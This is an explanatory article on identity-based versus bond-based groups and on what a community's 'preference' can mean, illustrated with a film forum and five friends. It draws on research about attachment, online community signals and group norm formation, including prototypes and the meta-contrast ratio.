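# What counts as a community's preference when members share an identity or personal ties

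## What is the difference between a group that shares an identity and one that shares personal ties?

Social psychologists sort groups by what holds them together. Some people stay in a group because they care about its topic or cause, and others because they care about the people in it. The difference matters to anyone who has to say what a group wants. Suppose two groups each ask an AI assistant, "What do we want?" One is a film photography forum with 60,000 members, most of whom have never exchanged a word. The other is a chat of five friends who met at university and take a trip together every summer.

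On the forum, "we" means roughly people who shoot on film, so it's still the same forum if one member leaves and another film photographer joins. In the chat, "we" means five particular people, and replacing one of them with a stranger would make it a different group.

The forum is an *identity group*, whose members are attached mainly to the group as a whole, its topic or its purpose. The chat is a *bond group*, whose members are attached mainly to one another. (Researchers call these "common-identity" and "common-bond" groups.) *Building Member Attachment in Online Communities* (Ren, Harper and colleagues, 2012) gives the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, as an example of an identity group, because a member may know hardly anyone else in it and still identify with the cause. Its online example of an identity group is a site where Starbucks customers suggest improvements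 to the company and show few signs of friendship with one another. Its online example of a bond group is a site that helps women find friends nearby.

Neither definition depends on size. In *Why do people participate in small online communities?* (2021), members of small topic forums on Reddit often said they had no interest in knowing the others as individuals. They interacted with the group as a whole and rarely one to one. A forum of fifty film photographers could be just as much an identity group as one of 60,000.

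### Two older views of what a group is

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly thought of a group as people who like one another. Lott and Lott (1965), in *Group Cohesiveness as Interpersonal Attraction*, defined a group's cohesiveness by the number and strength of its members' positive attitudes to one another. In theory, most researchers accepted that liking is only one of several independent forces that keep people in a group. But to create a cohesive group for an experiment, they typically told its members that they would probably like each other, and to measure cohesion, they generally asked how much each member liked the rest.

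On this view, groups grow wherever people have a decent chance to get to know each other. One study Lott and Lott reviewed looked at a housing project for married students who were war veterans. The distance between the houses and the direction they faced mattered most for friendship there. But contact wasn't always enough. Residents of another project, who felt that a housing shortage had forced them to live there, had a largely negative attitude to their neighbours.

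Ties of liking between members describe the five friends well, since five people make only ten pairs and all ten can be friendships. The forum's members make about 1.8 billion pairs. Brewer (2007), in *Social Identity and Close Relationships*, cites estimates that a person can keep up about 15 close ties and an extended network of around 150 people, and 150 people are a quarter of one percent of the forum. Friendships may well link some members in small clusters, but they can't be why a typical member cares about the forum as a whole. Plenty of forum members would also say they care about the group more than about the people in it, which would make no sense if a group were nothing more than its members' feelings for one another.

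*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979), which sets out social identity theory, defines a group as a collection of people who see themselves as members of the same social category, have some emotional stake in that membership, and roughly agree on how good the group is. The members need not interact or depend on one another. Part of each person's self-image comes from the categories they belong to, and since people want to think well of themselves, they want their own groups to compare well with others. The group they compare their own with is the *out-group*, and the comparison has to be relevant to them. Film photographers, for example, would more naturally compare themselves with digital photographers than with anglers.

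The evidence behind the theory came from experiments on groups whose members shared little more than a label. Experimenters split people into two groups at random but told them the split was based on a trivial test. Each person then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each one's code number and group. People tried to be fair but still favoured their own group, and they gave up larger gains for it when a smaller gain put it further ahead of the other group. The favouritism remained even when the experimenters told people that the split was random.

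Critics objected that the participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no common idea of the "right" way to behave. Only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and they didn't always act on it. Tajfel and Turner also asked why a mere hint about groups should make people expect competition, when it could as easily have suggested an even split. Their reply doesn't fully rule out the objection. But even if the objection is right, personal liking can't explain the result, because nobody knew whom they were paying.

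The same research can be read as evidence about personal ties or about shared identity. In summer-camp studies, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues let boys start to make friends, then split the new friends between two groups. The boys' friendships soon shifted towards their new groups. Lott and Lott count this as evidence that people come to like those they work and play with. Tajfel and Turner take the ease with which the old friendships dissolved as a sign that membership of opposing groups strongly governs behaviour. Both readings fit the results because the boys got new companions and a new group identity at the same time.

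### Measuring the two attachments separately

To find out whether the two kinds of group exist, researchers have to ask about the group and its members separately and see whether the answers differ. Prentice, Miller and Lightdale (1994) did this in two studies, reported in *Asymmetries in attachments to groups and to their members*. The first looked at university eating clubs, where students eat and socialise. Some clubs selected their members and others didn't, so the study compared groups that had similar activities but admitted people differently. The second covered a diverse sample of campus groups.

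In both studies, members of identity groups were more attached to the group than to the people in it. Members of bond groups also cared about the group, but they were just as attached to the people in it, and sometimes more so.

In the second study, people's attachment to their group was also more closely correlated with how they rated its individual members in bond groups than in identity groups. If one of the five friends no longer likes two of the others, he probably likes the chat less too, while a film photographer can find half the regulars insufferable and still be devoted to the forum. The correlation doesn't show which comes first. The friends may like the chat because they like each other, or liking the chat may make them like each other more.

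The members of these campus groups could run into each other on any day, unlike strangers on a forum. The gap between attachment to the group and attachment to its members is probably wider on a forum, where most members have no chance to become attached to each other, but this is an inference from the campus results.

Brewer collects evidence about individuals rather than groups. One team of psychologists adapted a questionnaire on anxiety and avoidance in romantic relationships to ask about groups. People's anxiety about their groups correlated only 0.46 with their anxiety about close relationships, and the correlation for avoidance was 0.33. So someone can be at ease in groups and nervous with partners, or the reverse. Another team analysed more than 2,500 college students' answers to a loneliness questionnaire and found that having people to turn to and feeling part of a group were related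 but distinct. The distinction shouldn't be drawn too sharply, because one of the "group" items was "I feel part of a group of friends", and friends can feel that they belong to their circle as well as to each other.

### Most groups are a mixture

Tajfel and Turner described one extreme at which only personal relationships govern how people treat each other, and another at which only group membership does. They doubted that anyone would find a pure case of either in real life, but old friends come close to the first and soldiers of opposing armies in battle come close to the second. Online communities also fall in between. Ren and colleagues count GNOME, a volunteer project that builds a user interface for the Linux operating system, as both kinds of group. Its contributors share a purpose, and many also travel to its events to see old friends.

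A community can also cultivate both kinds of attachment. Ren and colleagues ran a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a film website, in which some members got features that drew attention to a group within the site and others got features that drew attention to individual members. Both sets of features increased attachment and visits, though the group features had larger effects.

The mixture need not be even. *Distinguishing Topical and Social Groups Based on Common Identity and Bond Theory*, a 2013 paper on the same theory, describes groups as very often leaning towards one kind of attachment, whether or not the two are ends of a single scale. The film forum may have forty regulars who meet for walks with their cameras and would miss each other. The five friends may have a name for themselves and a running rivalry with another table at the pub quiz. The forum is still mainly an identity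 group and the chat mainly a bond group, but an assistant that relied only on these labels would misjudge the forty regulars, and the friends on quiz night.

### Four things "what we want" can mean

None of this psychological research involved an AI system. It concerns what members are attached to, which is a separate question from what they want. The phrase "the community's preference" can refer to at least four things.

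A community's preference can mean the spread of its members' *private preferences* (what each member wants, whether or not the member says so), which need not contain a single answer. It can mean the members' *expressed preferences*, what they say or vote for in a given setting, which may change with the setting. It can also mean a *norm*, a shared standard of behaviour. A descriptive norm is what members do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. Of these norms, an injunctive norm that members hold each other to sounds most like a preference. Finally, a community's preference can mean a decision the group has reached by a procedure its members accept, such as a vote or a system of turns.

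In a small, harmonious group all four may coincide, but they don't have to. Suppose the forum has been arguing about whether members may post digitally retouched scans of their negatives, and the friends are planning this year's trip.

| What "we want" refers to | The forum, on retouched scans | The five friends, on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Private preferences | Most members would enjoy seeing them | Three want a cottage, two want to camp |
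| Expressed preferences | Most comments on the subject are against them | All five write that they're happy with anything |
| Norm | Members don't post them, and correct newcomers who do | Everyone comes, or the trip is off |
| Decision | After a poll, they may go in a separate section | It's Maya's turn to choose, and she books a campsite |

An assistant that read the forum's comments would report that the community dislikes retouching. That would match what members write, even though most of them would enjoy retouched pictures. But the norm against retouching may also reflect a real preference. A member can sincerely like retouched pictures and also sincerely think they don't belong on a film forum, because the forum exists for people who do without such tools.

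What a group's members do (the descriptive norm) can differ from what they approve of (the injunctive norm). On a forum whose injunctive norm forbids retouching scans, for example, light retouching is still the descriptive norm if half the members quietly adjust the contrast before posting.

A count of the friends' private preferences favors the cottage by three votes to two, but it misses what may matter most to them, which is whether everyone can come. All five might prefer a damp campsite with everyone there to a lovely cottage with two people missing, and a question about accommodation wouldn't reveal that. The chat log wouldn't help the assistant much either, because all five said they were happy with anything.

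Maya's campsite is the group's decision, even though most of the friends privately wanted something else, because they agreed to take turns. A decision counts as the group's if the members accept the procedure behind it, and it can still count when it is nobody's first choice. Suppose 2,000 of the forum's 60,000 members voted in the poll. If the members accept that the moderators may settle such questions by a poll of whoever turns up, the forum has decided. Otherwise, the poll only records the preferences of about 3 percent of them.

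## How can one tell which kind of group an online community is?

The examples of the film forum and the five friends specified what held each group together, but finding this out for a real community takes evidence. The most direct way to get it is to ask members how they feel about the group and, separately, about the people in it, as Prentice and colleagues did on campus.

Sassenberg (2002), in *Common Bond and Common Identity Groups on the Internet*, applied this approach to 94 users of German chat channels. People went to on-topic channels to discuss a particular subject and to off-topic channels to chat about anything. Sassenberg concluded that the on-topic channels were mainly identity groups and the off-topic channels mainly bond groups.

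Prentice and colleagues placed groups on a single continuum, so moving closer to the bond end means moving away from the identity end. Sassenberg argued for two separate dimensions, so a group can be high or low on both. MovieLens was once low on both. According to Ren and colleagues, until 2005 people registered there to get film recommendations and had little awareness of the other members or of the site as a community. A single continuum would place MovieLens somewhere in the middle, beside GNOME, whose contributors care about both their project and each other.

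A later survey of MovieLens members also suggests that attachment to a group and attachment to individual members are two dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. Ren and colleagues asked people how attached they felt to their group within the site and to another member they had often seen there. People who felt more of one attachment tended to feel more of the other, with a correlation of 0.42 among those whose version of the site emphasised groups and 0.69 among those whose version emphasised individuals. If the two attachments were opposites, both correlations should be negative. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because it compared people rather than groups and some people give everything high ratings. But it's a good reason to ask how much of each attachment a community has, rather than which one.

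### Reading the traces that members leave

An assistant on a forum can rarely survey the members, but it may be able to track who replies to whom and what they talk about. *Distinguishing Topical and Social Groups Based on Common Identity and Bond Theory*, by Grabowicz and colleagues, tested how well such data can separate topical groups from social ones. The data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where by the end of 2008 users had created about half a million groups and left 238 million comments on each other's photos.

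The theory makes two predictions that a computer can check. Friends answer each other, so comments in a bond group should often go both ways. Friends also talk about whatever is going on in their lives, so a bond group's topics should vary widely, while an identity group should keep to its subject.

For the first prediction, Grabowicz and colleagues measured the reciprocity inside a group:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{E_{\text{rec}}/2}{E_{\text{rec}}/2 + E_{\text{nrec}}}$$

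Here $E_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of links between members that the other person returned, and $E_{\text{nrec}}$ is the number that weren't returned. Returned links come in pairs, so the formula halves their number. Suppose 150 pairs of members on the film forum have commented on each other's photos, and in another 850 pairs only one member has commented. Then $r_{\text{int}}$ is 150/1,000, or 0.15. If nine of the friends' ten pairs have links in both directions and the tenth has a link in only one, their $r_{\text{int}}$ is 0.9.

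Some people answer everyone, though, so a high score may only mean that the members are polite. A further measure therefore compares reciprocity inside the group with reciprocity between members and outsiders:

$$u = \frac{r_{\text{int}} + 1}{r_{\text{ext}} + 1}$$

If the friends score 0.9 among themselves and 0.8 with outsiders, $u$ is 1.9/1.8, or about 1.06, and they treat each other much as they treat outsiders. If they score only 0.2 with outsiders, $u$ is about 1.58.

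For the spread of topics, Grabowicz and colleagues used the tags on the photos that members commented on, and calculated their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is tag $t$'s share of all the tags. If eight tags from the forum are "film" four times, "Leica" twice and "darkroom" twice, their entropy is 1.5. Eight tags from the friends' photos might all be different (a wedding, a dog, a broken tent), which gives an entropy of 3. Entropy tends to grow with the number of tags, so the researchers divided each group's entropy by the average for groups with the same number of tags.

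Testing these measures required groups that people had already classified. Labelers read the comments, tags and group descriptions, looking for signs that members knew each other, such as real names, shared memories and jokes. They called a group about Austrian airliners topical because its members mostly discussed aeroplanes. Other groups were harder to classify. "Camp Baby 2008" had a specific subject, a two-day event for young mothers, but comments such as "I love Mindy and can not wait to see her again!!" suggested personal ties.

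Three people independently labelled 101 groups, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They went on to label 565 user-created groups in all, about 48 percent of them as social.

As predicted, social groups had more reciprocal comments and a wider spread of tags than topical groups of similar size. Reciprocity in contact lists did not differ between the two, probably because Flickr users often add strangers as contacts just to follow their photos. A record of who replies to whom can therefore be a better guide to friendship than a site's list of "friends".

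A program trained on these and other measures matched the labelers' verdict for 80 percent of the groups, while guessing would have matched about half. Its accuracy was close to 95 percent for groups with clear-cut scores but fell below 60 percent for groups with mixed scores. The labelers also disagreed more about the mixed groups. Part of the difficulty was that they had to choose "social" or "topical" even when a group was plainly both.

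The success with tags is less impressive than it looks because labelers were told to treat consistent tags as evidence of a topical group, so a measure of tag consistency was bound to predict their labels fairly well. Reciprocity is better evidence because labelers were told to look for friendly and personal comments, not to count how many people answered. Private messages are better evidence still, because the labelers never saw them. Members of social groups sent each other about twice as many as members of topical groups of similar size. However, the study didn't ask members what they were attached to. It also included only groups with more than 100 internal comments and far more activity than chance would produce, so it provides little evidence about forums where most people just read.

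Personal content is an especially unreliable sign of friendship. In *Why do people participate in small online communities?*, an interview study by Hwang and Foote, members of small Reddit forums enjoyed each other's personal stories and projects but took little interest in who had posted them. One said he didn't really pay attention to usernames. A member asking someone how last week's job interview went is probably better evidence of friendship, because it shows interest in the person as well as the story.

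### Turnover, newcomers and off-topic talk

*Applying Common Identity and Bond Theory to Design of Online Communities* (Ren, Kraut and Kiesler, 2007) predicts how each kind of community will behave over time. Bond groups should be vulnerable to turnover. If Maya leaves the chat, the friends who were there mostly for her have less reason to stay, whereas members of the film forum can still talk about film after a regular leaves. Bond groups should also be harder for newcomers to join, because existing members already have strong ties with each other.

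Off-topic talk should be normal in a bond group but not in an identity group. It may also change which kind of group a community is. Ren and Kraut (2014) explain in *Agent-Based Modeling to Inform Online Community Design* that off-topic messages get in the way of people who came for information but let members tell personal stories and form relationships. A forum that deletes every digression may therefore keep its members from becoming friends. Ren and Kraut simulated different kinds of communities and found that members could become more committed when topics were broad and there were many messages. But the simulated members were designed to behave according to theories of motivation, so the result shows what those theories imply and can't confirm them.

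Turnover looks easier to measure. *How growth & time affect online communities*, which compares Reddit forums, suggests counting the share of one month's participants who don't return the next month. *Which subreddits are the stickiest*, another analysis of Reddit comments, found that the vast majority of people who comment in a forum eventually leave for good, but newcomers replace them and the forum carries on. It also points out that monthly counts record a loss when someone takes a month off, even if that person later becomes a loyal contributor.

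A forum that thrives while nearly all its members are replaced can't depend much on particular friendships. But high turnover alone doesn't show that a community is an identity group, because people leave most online communities quickly. Ren and colleagues cite a study of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, in which 68 percent of newcomers never appeared again after their first post. Many would-be bond groups must also lose people at that rate and then fail.

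Looking at who leaves after whom would be more informative. If the theory is right, when someone leaves a bond group, the people who talked most with them should be more likely to leave too, while on the film forum such departures should be largely unrelated. This is an inference from the theory, not an established test. It could also mislead, since two friends may quit in the same week because they both lost interest in film.

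### When the design of a site changes

The signs also depend on what a site lets its members see. In the six-month experiment on MovieLens, Ren and colleagues randomly split 4,818 people among three versions of the site. The 1,544 people in the control condition kept the old version, 1,625 got features about groups, and 1,649 got features about individuals.

The researchers sorted members with similar tastes into ten film groups named after animals. Members of the Tigers who got the group features could see which films the Tigers liked, how their group ranked against the others, and a news feed mostly about the Tigers' own ratings and posts. Members who got the individual features saw profile pages with names, pictures and home towns, and lists of films that both they and the page's owner had rated highly. Their news feed repeatedly showed the same few people so that members would get used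 to seeing them.

| Average for each version | Old site | Group features | Individual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits during the experiment | 4.96 | 7.15 | 5.52 |
| Attachment to own film group (1 to 5) | 1.69 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Attachment to a member they had often seen (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| Attachment to MovieLens as a whole (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 4.19 | 3.95 |

The group features raised visits by 44 percent and the individual features by 11 percent. As intended, the group features raised attachment to the film group more than any other kind of attachment. The individual features also reliably raised only attachment to the film group, which was not their purpose, and the small rise in attachment to a familiar member could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that a design can build attachment to a group among strangers, but not that it can turn them into friends.

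One reason may be that people hardly used the individual features. Only 20 of the 1,649 people who had them left a comment on anyone's profile. Most people came to MovieLens for films, and friendships take repeated contact. Ren and colleagues therefore ran an hour-long laboratory experiment in which 56 people had to try the features. Both sets of features raised attachment to the group and to individuals, but the participants were new to the site and were imagining how they would feel after six months as members.

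The attachment scores from the main experiment need some caution too. The visit counts cover everyone, but the attachment scores come from a survey that only 14.2 percent of recipients answered. Those 280 people had visited the site more often than the rest. An assistant that polled a forum about its members' attachment would probably have the same problem, since the members who care least about the forum are the least likely to reply.

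With the individual features, newcomers visited more often than newcomers on the old site (6.0 times against 5.0), but established members visited less often than their counterparts (4.2 times against 4.8). Neither set of features kept people on the site for longer overall. A site's owners can't turn it into a circle of friends just by deciding to, especially if the people already there came for something else.

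In *Increasing Commitment to Online Communities by Designing for Social Presence*, Farzan, Dabbish and colleagues (2011) tried something similar with a Facebook version of Tetris. Players joined teams, although each person played alone. Some saw their teammates' names, pictures and scores, some saw only how the teams ranked, and some saw both. A control group competed against their own earlier scores.

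In the first experiment, with 931 players, people on teams played an average of 3.74 sessions, compared with 2.41 in the control group. The three team designs didn't differ significantly, so one couldn't have told which design a player had by counting sessions. But players who saw their teammates also checked the score tables more often, and once Farzan and colleagues took this into account, the design had no separate effect on how much they played. There was weaker evidence that the team rankings increased play by making players more interested in teams, and it disappeared in the second experiment.

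That experiment, with 3,869 players, also included a version in which people had no team and competed with everyone on the site. They played about as much as people on teams. A community may therefore be busy because of competition or a good game rather than either kind of attachment. In the same experiment, people who saw both teammates and team rankings checked each less often than people who saw only one, although they played just as much. What people look at is better evidence of what they care about than how often they visit. The site's operator can usually see page views, but an assistant that reads only posts can't.

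### Is a small group a bond group?

The number of members is the easiest sign to check, and it is useful because nobody can be friends with 60,000 people. In *Community Structure in Large Networks*, Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008) suggested that groups shift from personal ties to a shared identity at about 100 members.

A study of more than 100 networks looked for sets of points with many links inside and few links to the rest. It used a measure called conductance, which is roughly the number of links that cross a set's boundary divided by the number inside it. A lower score means a better-separated group. A circle of friends with 40 links among themselves and two to other people would score 0.05. For each size, the researchers searched for the set with the lowest score. As size increased, the best sets became better separated up to about 100 members, then gradually blended into the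 rest of the network.

Leskovec and colleagues reasoned that the small, well-separated sets were probably bond groups. They suggested that at around 100 members, personal ties become too hard to keep up, and the group either dies or becomes an identity group. This fits the estimate of around 150 people in a person's extended network, but the researchers had data only on links and didn't measure anyone's attachment. The general pattern also appeared in a network of products that people buy together on Amazon. Products don't form friendships, so the limits of human friendship can't be the whole explanation.

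The Flickr study gives some support for using size to tell the two kinds apart, since its social groups averaged 35 members and its topical groups about 172. But some topical groups are small. Hwang and Foote interviewed 20 Reddit users recruited from ten small forums, which had between 5 and 240 contributors in a typical month. In all but one of the forums, members were mostly strangers and did not get to know one another. People came for the narrow subject and felt that the others were like them.

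The exception was a forum for a group of friends, many of whom had met through the Reddit forum for their city. It had about 50 contributors a month, as did another forum in the study, for fans of a band that no longer plays. An assistant that classified forums by size would have treated the two as the same kind of group.

A community's size is much more useful for ruling out a bond group than for identifying one. The result might differ outside Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms and several of the interviewees mostly read without posting. In a small group that uses real names, people may find it harder to ignore each other.

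The answer also depends on whom one counts. In the interview study, a forum with up to 10,000 subscribers could count as small if no more than about 100 people contributed in a month. Likewise, only a few hundred of the film forum's 60,000 members might ever post. If forty of those write most of the comments and meet for walks, the comments will make the forum look much more close-knit than its membership as a whole is.

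### A checklist

These studies mostly looked at sites where strangers can meet. In a private chat like the five friends', every message goes to everyone, so it's often hard to tell who is answering whom, and there may be no tags to count. Applying the same signs to private chats is therefore an inference. Using them to guide an AI assistant is also an inference, because the Flickr program was trained to match labels, not to serve a community.

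| What to check | More like an identity group | More like a bond group | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Mostly go one way | Often go both ways | Taking a long argument between two strangers for a friendship |
| Topics | Stay close to the subject | Wander | Forgetting that moderators may have deleted the digressions |
| Personal stories | People respond to the story | People follow up on the person's life | Taking every intimate post as a sign of closeness |
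| Departures | The others carry on | The leaver's closest contacts go too | Ignoring a common cause, such as a change in the site's rules |
| Newcomers | Fit in if they know the subject | Need to get to know people | Mistaking experts' impatience with beginners for a closed circle |
| Active members | Any number | Rarely more than 100 or so | Assuming that a small group must be a group of friends |

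## How do norms form in each kind of group?

Someone who joins the film forum can guess some of its norms before reading any posts. The forum is for people who shoot on film, so heavy digital editing is probably unwelcome. A newcomer to the five friends' chat could guess very little, because its norms come from what those particular people have said and done. They might plan nothing before noon because one of them works nights, or give the best bed to whoever does the booking.

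Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2005), in *Individuality and Social Influence in Groups*, call these the deductive and inductive routes to a group identity. On the deductive route, members start from something they know they have in common, such as a cause or a rival, and work out how people like them should think and behave. On the inductive route, they work out what "we" are like from what individual members say and do.

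Identity groups should rely more on deduction and bond groups more on induction, but Postmes and colleagues expect to find some of each in nearly every real group. In an earlier experiment, several of the same researchers found that anonymous strangers who didn't expect to meet again could still form a norm through conversation. Something similar probably happens on the film forum when "we shoot on film" doesn't answer a question, such as whether to name the lab that developed a picture. The first few people to post may set the norm without meaning to.

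Later members can then take the norm as given. *Social Identity, Self-Categorization, and the Communication of Group Norms* (Hogg and Reid, 2006) describes Muzafer Sherif's experiments in the 1930s, in which small groups in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The movement was an optical illusion, so there was no right answer, but people's estimates converged on the average of their group's range. In a later study, such a norm survived after newcomers had replaced all the original members. A norm that looks like part of what a forum stands for may therefore have started as the habit of a few people who left years ago.

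### Two experiments with chat groups

Postmes and colleagues tested the two routes by varying whether members could tell each other apart. If people deduce a norm from what they share, seeing each other as individuals should distract them from it. If they build a norm from individual contributions, they need to see who is contributing.

The researchers measured a group's influence by its *polarisation*, which happens when members who lean one way before a discussion lean further that way after it. In the first experiment, 96 students at the University of Amsterdam, who didn't know each other, formed 32 groups of three. Some students chose adjectives from a list to describe themselves and two friends, and were then told that the computer had matched them with people who could well have been their close friends. Others answered 43 questions about politics and values, and were told that their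 group shared their view of the world. In fact, the computer had assigned everyone at random.

Each group then spent 15 minutes in an online chat discussing the spread of temporary jobs and another 15 discussing a plan to build an airport in the sea. A pilot study had shown that students were generally against both and expected other students to agree. Half the groups saw their members' pictures beside the chat, and the other half saw only codes such as "b4". Afterwards the students gave their own opinions in private. Software failures reduced the number of groups analysed to 30.

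The second experiment, with 72 students in 24 groups of three, created the groups through shared activities instead of a made-up test. In the bond groups, members learned each other's names by throwing a ball, did trust falls, and made a poster on which each member portrayed another. In the identity groups, members took turns arguing about a proposed tax on graduates, gave each other positive feedback, and made a poster of the group's views. All the groups then discussed online whether the internet should be regulated. This time the researchers also asked members for their opinions before the discussion and, afterwards, what they thought the rest of their group believed.

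Higher scores in the table mean stronger agreement with the side that students already leaned towards.

| Average score after the discussion | Members could identify each other | Members were anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, own opinion (1 to 9): identity groups | 5.88 | 6.93 |
| Experiment 1, own opinion (1 to 9): bond groups | 7.17 | 5.76 |
| Experiment 2, own opinion (1 to 7): identity groups | 4.19 | 5.02 |
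| Experiment 2, own opinion (1 to 7): bond groups | 4.93 | 4.28 |
| Experiment 2, the group's perceived opinion (1 to 7): identity groups | 4.61 | 5.36 |
| Experiment 2, the group's perceived opinion (1 to 7): bond groups | 5.13 | 4.49 |

Anonymity strengthened the norm in identity groups and weakened it in bond groups. This reversal was statistically significant for all three measures, but some of the comparisons within one kind of group were not. In the second experiment, for example, the difference in bond members' own opinions was not significant (p = 0.13). When Postmes and colleagues pooled the two experiments, anonymity had a reliable effect on opinions in both kinds of group. The effects were about equally strong (a correlation of 0.39) but in opposite directions.

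Personal liking doesn't seem to explain the results. Members of bond groups in the first experiment felt closer to each other, but groups whose members felt closer weren't reliably more polarised. Stronger identification with the group doesn't seem to explain the results either, because people in the second experiment identified with their group about equally in all four conditions.

In the second experiment, identity groups and bond groups reached their positions differently. In the chat logs, identity groups wrote less than bond groups, an average of 463 words compared with 615, and kept returning to the subject. They mentioned regulation or freedom about 12 times per discussion, compared with 6 in bond groups, after adjusting for length. Anonymous identity groups took a fairly extreme position almost from the start and then changed little. Bond groups whose members could identify each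 other moved between subjects and personal experiences, and their opinions became steadily more extreme as they talked. This was the only condition in which opinions changed significantly during the discussion.

The order of the messages may therefore matter to an assistant that reads them. The first ten comments in a thread on the film forum may already show the forum's norm, because people arrived with it, while the first ten messages in the friends' chat may show only where each person started. If the assistant summarised both after ten messages, it would be more likely to be wrong about the friends. This is an inference from how students' opinions moved in 15-minute chats.

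The experimental groups also differed a lot from real ones. The "friends" had either met that day or had only heard from a computer that they would get on. A group of three gives everyone a chance to speak, which a forum of 60,000 can't. The results are better evidence that the two processes exist than that old friends or large forums behave in exactly this way.

### When differences hold a group together

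Postmes and colleagues draw on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought a village can hold together because its people do different jobs and each contributes something the others don't. Among the friends, one may be a vegetarian who plans everything and another may turn up without a tent. If shared features were the only source of a group identity, these differences would make the friends less of a group.

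In the first experiment in *Sharing differences*, Jans, Postmes and Van der Zee (2012) tested this idea by having 39 groups of four students spend ten minutes drawing team T-shirts. Some groups copied a design that the experimenters said was distinctive of their group. In the others, each member designed a quarter of the shirt and copied it onto everyone else's, so all four wore matching shirts and each could point to their own part.

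Students who had designed their own shirts identified more with their group (5.28 against 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 7) and saw it more as a single unit (5.41 against 4.78). They didn't appear to have put more effort into the shirts, as two people who rated effort from the available photographs found no reliable difference.

In the second experiment, 93 students in groups of three received false feedback from a personality test that their group's members were either very similar or very different. In groups that believed they were different, people identified more with the group when they had designed the shirt themselves. In groups that believed they were similar, people identified more with the group when the design was ready-made, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

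Each student also decided whether to share an imaginary €20 with the group. The experimenters would double any shared money and divide it equally among the three members. A student who shared would get back about €13, while the group as a whole would gain €20. About 84 percent shared. The pattern was the same as for identification, though the increase in sharing among the "different" groups that designed their own shirts was not quite statistically significant.

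Three earlier studies, reported in *The induction of shared identity* (2011), suggest why contributions matter. Members who had shaped their group's identity themselves felt more distinctive as individuals. Those who felt more distinctive also tended to see the group more as a unit, and seeing it that way predicted how much they identified with it.

These experiments show that differences can support an identity, but they don't show which norms will follow, because none of the T-shirt groups had to agree on anything. They also suggest an assistant could misread the five friends by looking for what they all have in common. For example, a group with no shared favourite dish may still have a firm norm that whoever is cooking chooses the food.

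### How an out-group can move a norm

Self-categorisation theory extends Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory. It holds that members conform to their group's *prototype*, the position that best represents the group. This position is close to those of the group's members and far from those of a comparison group. Hogg and Reid regard a group's norm as a prototype that its members share. A prototype depends on the comparison, so people should picture vegetarians differently when comparing them with vegans than when comparing them with meat-eaters.

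The *meta-contrast ratio* puts a number on this idea. It divides a position's mean distance from the out-group by its mean distance from the other members:

$$M_i = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}|x_i - y_k|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}|x_i - x_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of member $i$, the $x_j$ are the positions of the other $n-1$ members, and the $y_k$ are the positions of the $m$ people in the out-group. The member with the highest ratio holds the most prototypical position.

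Suppose five members of the film forum rate how strict it should be about digital editing, from 1 (anything goes) to 9 (no editing at all). They choose 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, which gives a mean of 6.4 and a median of 6. Three digital photographers choose 2, 3 and 4 on the same scale. The forum member who chose 7 differs from the digital photographers by 5, 4 and 3 points, a mean of 4, and from the other forum members by 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, a mean of 1.25. The ratio of the first mean to the second is 4/1.25, or 3.2.

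Now suppose the members instead compare themselves with a club of darkroom purists, who all choose 9.

| Member's position | Mean distance from the other members | Mean distance from digital photographers | Ratio | Mean distance from darkroom purists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.14 | 4 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | **3.0** |
| 7 | 1.25 | 4 | **3.2** | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

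The prototype is 7 when members have digital photographers in mind and 6 when they have the purists in mind, although none of the five has changed their own opinion. An assistant that asked all five and averaged their answers would report 6.4 both times. That average is a fair summary of what they each want, but it doesn't reflect the change in what they regard as typical of the forum.

Whoever chooses the comparison therefore has some power over the norm. The member at 7 looks like a model film photographer while everyone is complaining about digital, but rather extreme once someone mentions the purists. Hogg and Reid point out that leaders can use this by drawing attention to whichever out-group makes them look most typical. Leaders who are more prototypical of their group do seem to have more influence over it, according to a meta-analysis of 20 studies cited by Spears (2021) in *Social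 Influence and Group Identity*.

A group's norm also depends on where members draw the group's boundary. In one study that Spears describes, radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when the researchers presented both as part of the same movement, but not when they presented the radicals as an out-group. If the forum's members saw the purists as fellow film photographers, the purists might pull the forum's norm towards 9 instead of pushing it away.

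*A Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model Based on the Principle of Meta-Contrast* (Salzarulo, 2006) replaces the ratio with a weighted difference between the two distances, so that the out-group can count for more or less. Fitting the model to experimental data gave the out-group a weight of 0.08 and the members' own positions a weight of 0.92. In a simplified version of the model with fixed group membership, the digital photographers move the prototype from the members' mean of 6.4 to about 6.7, and the purists move it to about 6.2.

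The two formulas can shift the prototype in opposite directions. If the digital photographers were further away, at 1, 2 and 3, the ratio would no longer favour 7 over 6, because both would score 4.0. The simplified weighted difference would instead move the prototype slightly further from the out-group, to about 6.8. The theory's general idea, that people prefer positions that set their group apart, is easier to defend than any particular number.

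### How strong is the evidence for prototypes?

The theory's best support comes from experiments that make an out-group or a shared category obvious. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, predicted that a group confronted with risk-takers would become more cautious. Postmes and colleagues list this experiment among those in which people polarised once they had another group in mind. They add that most of this evidence comes from people who were alone rather than in a discussion.

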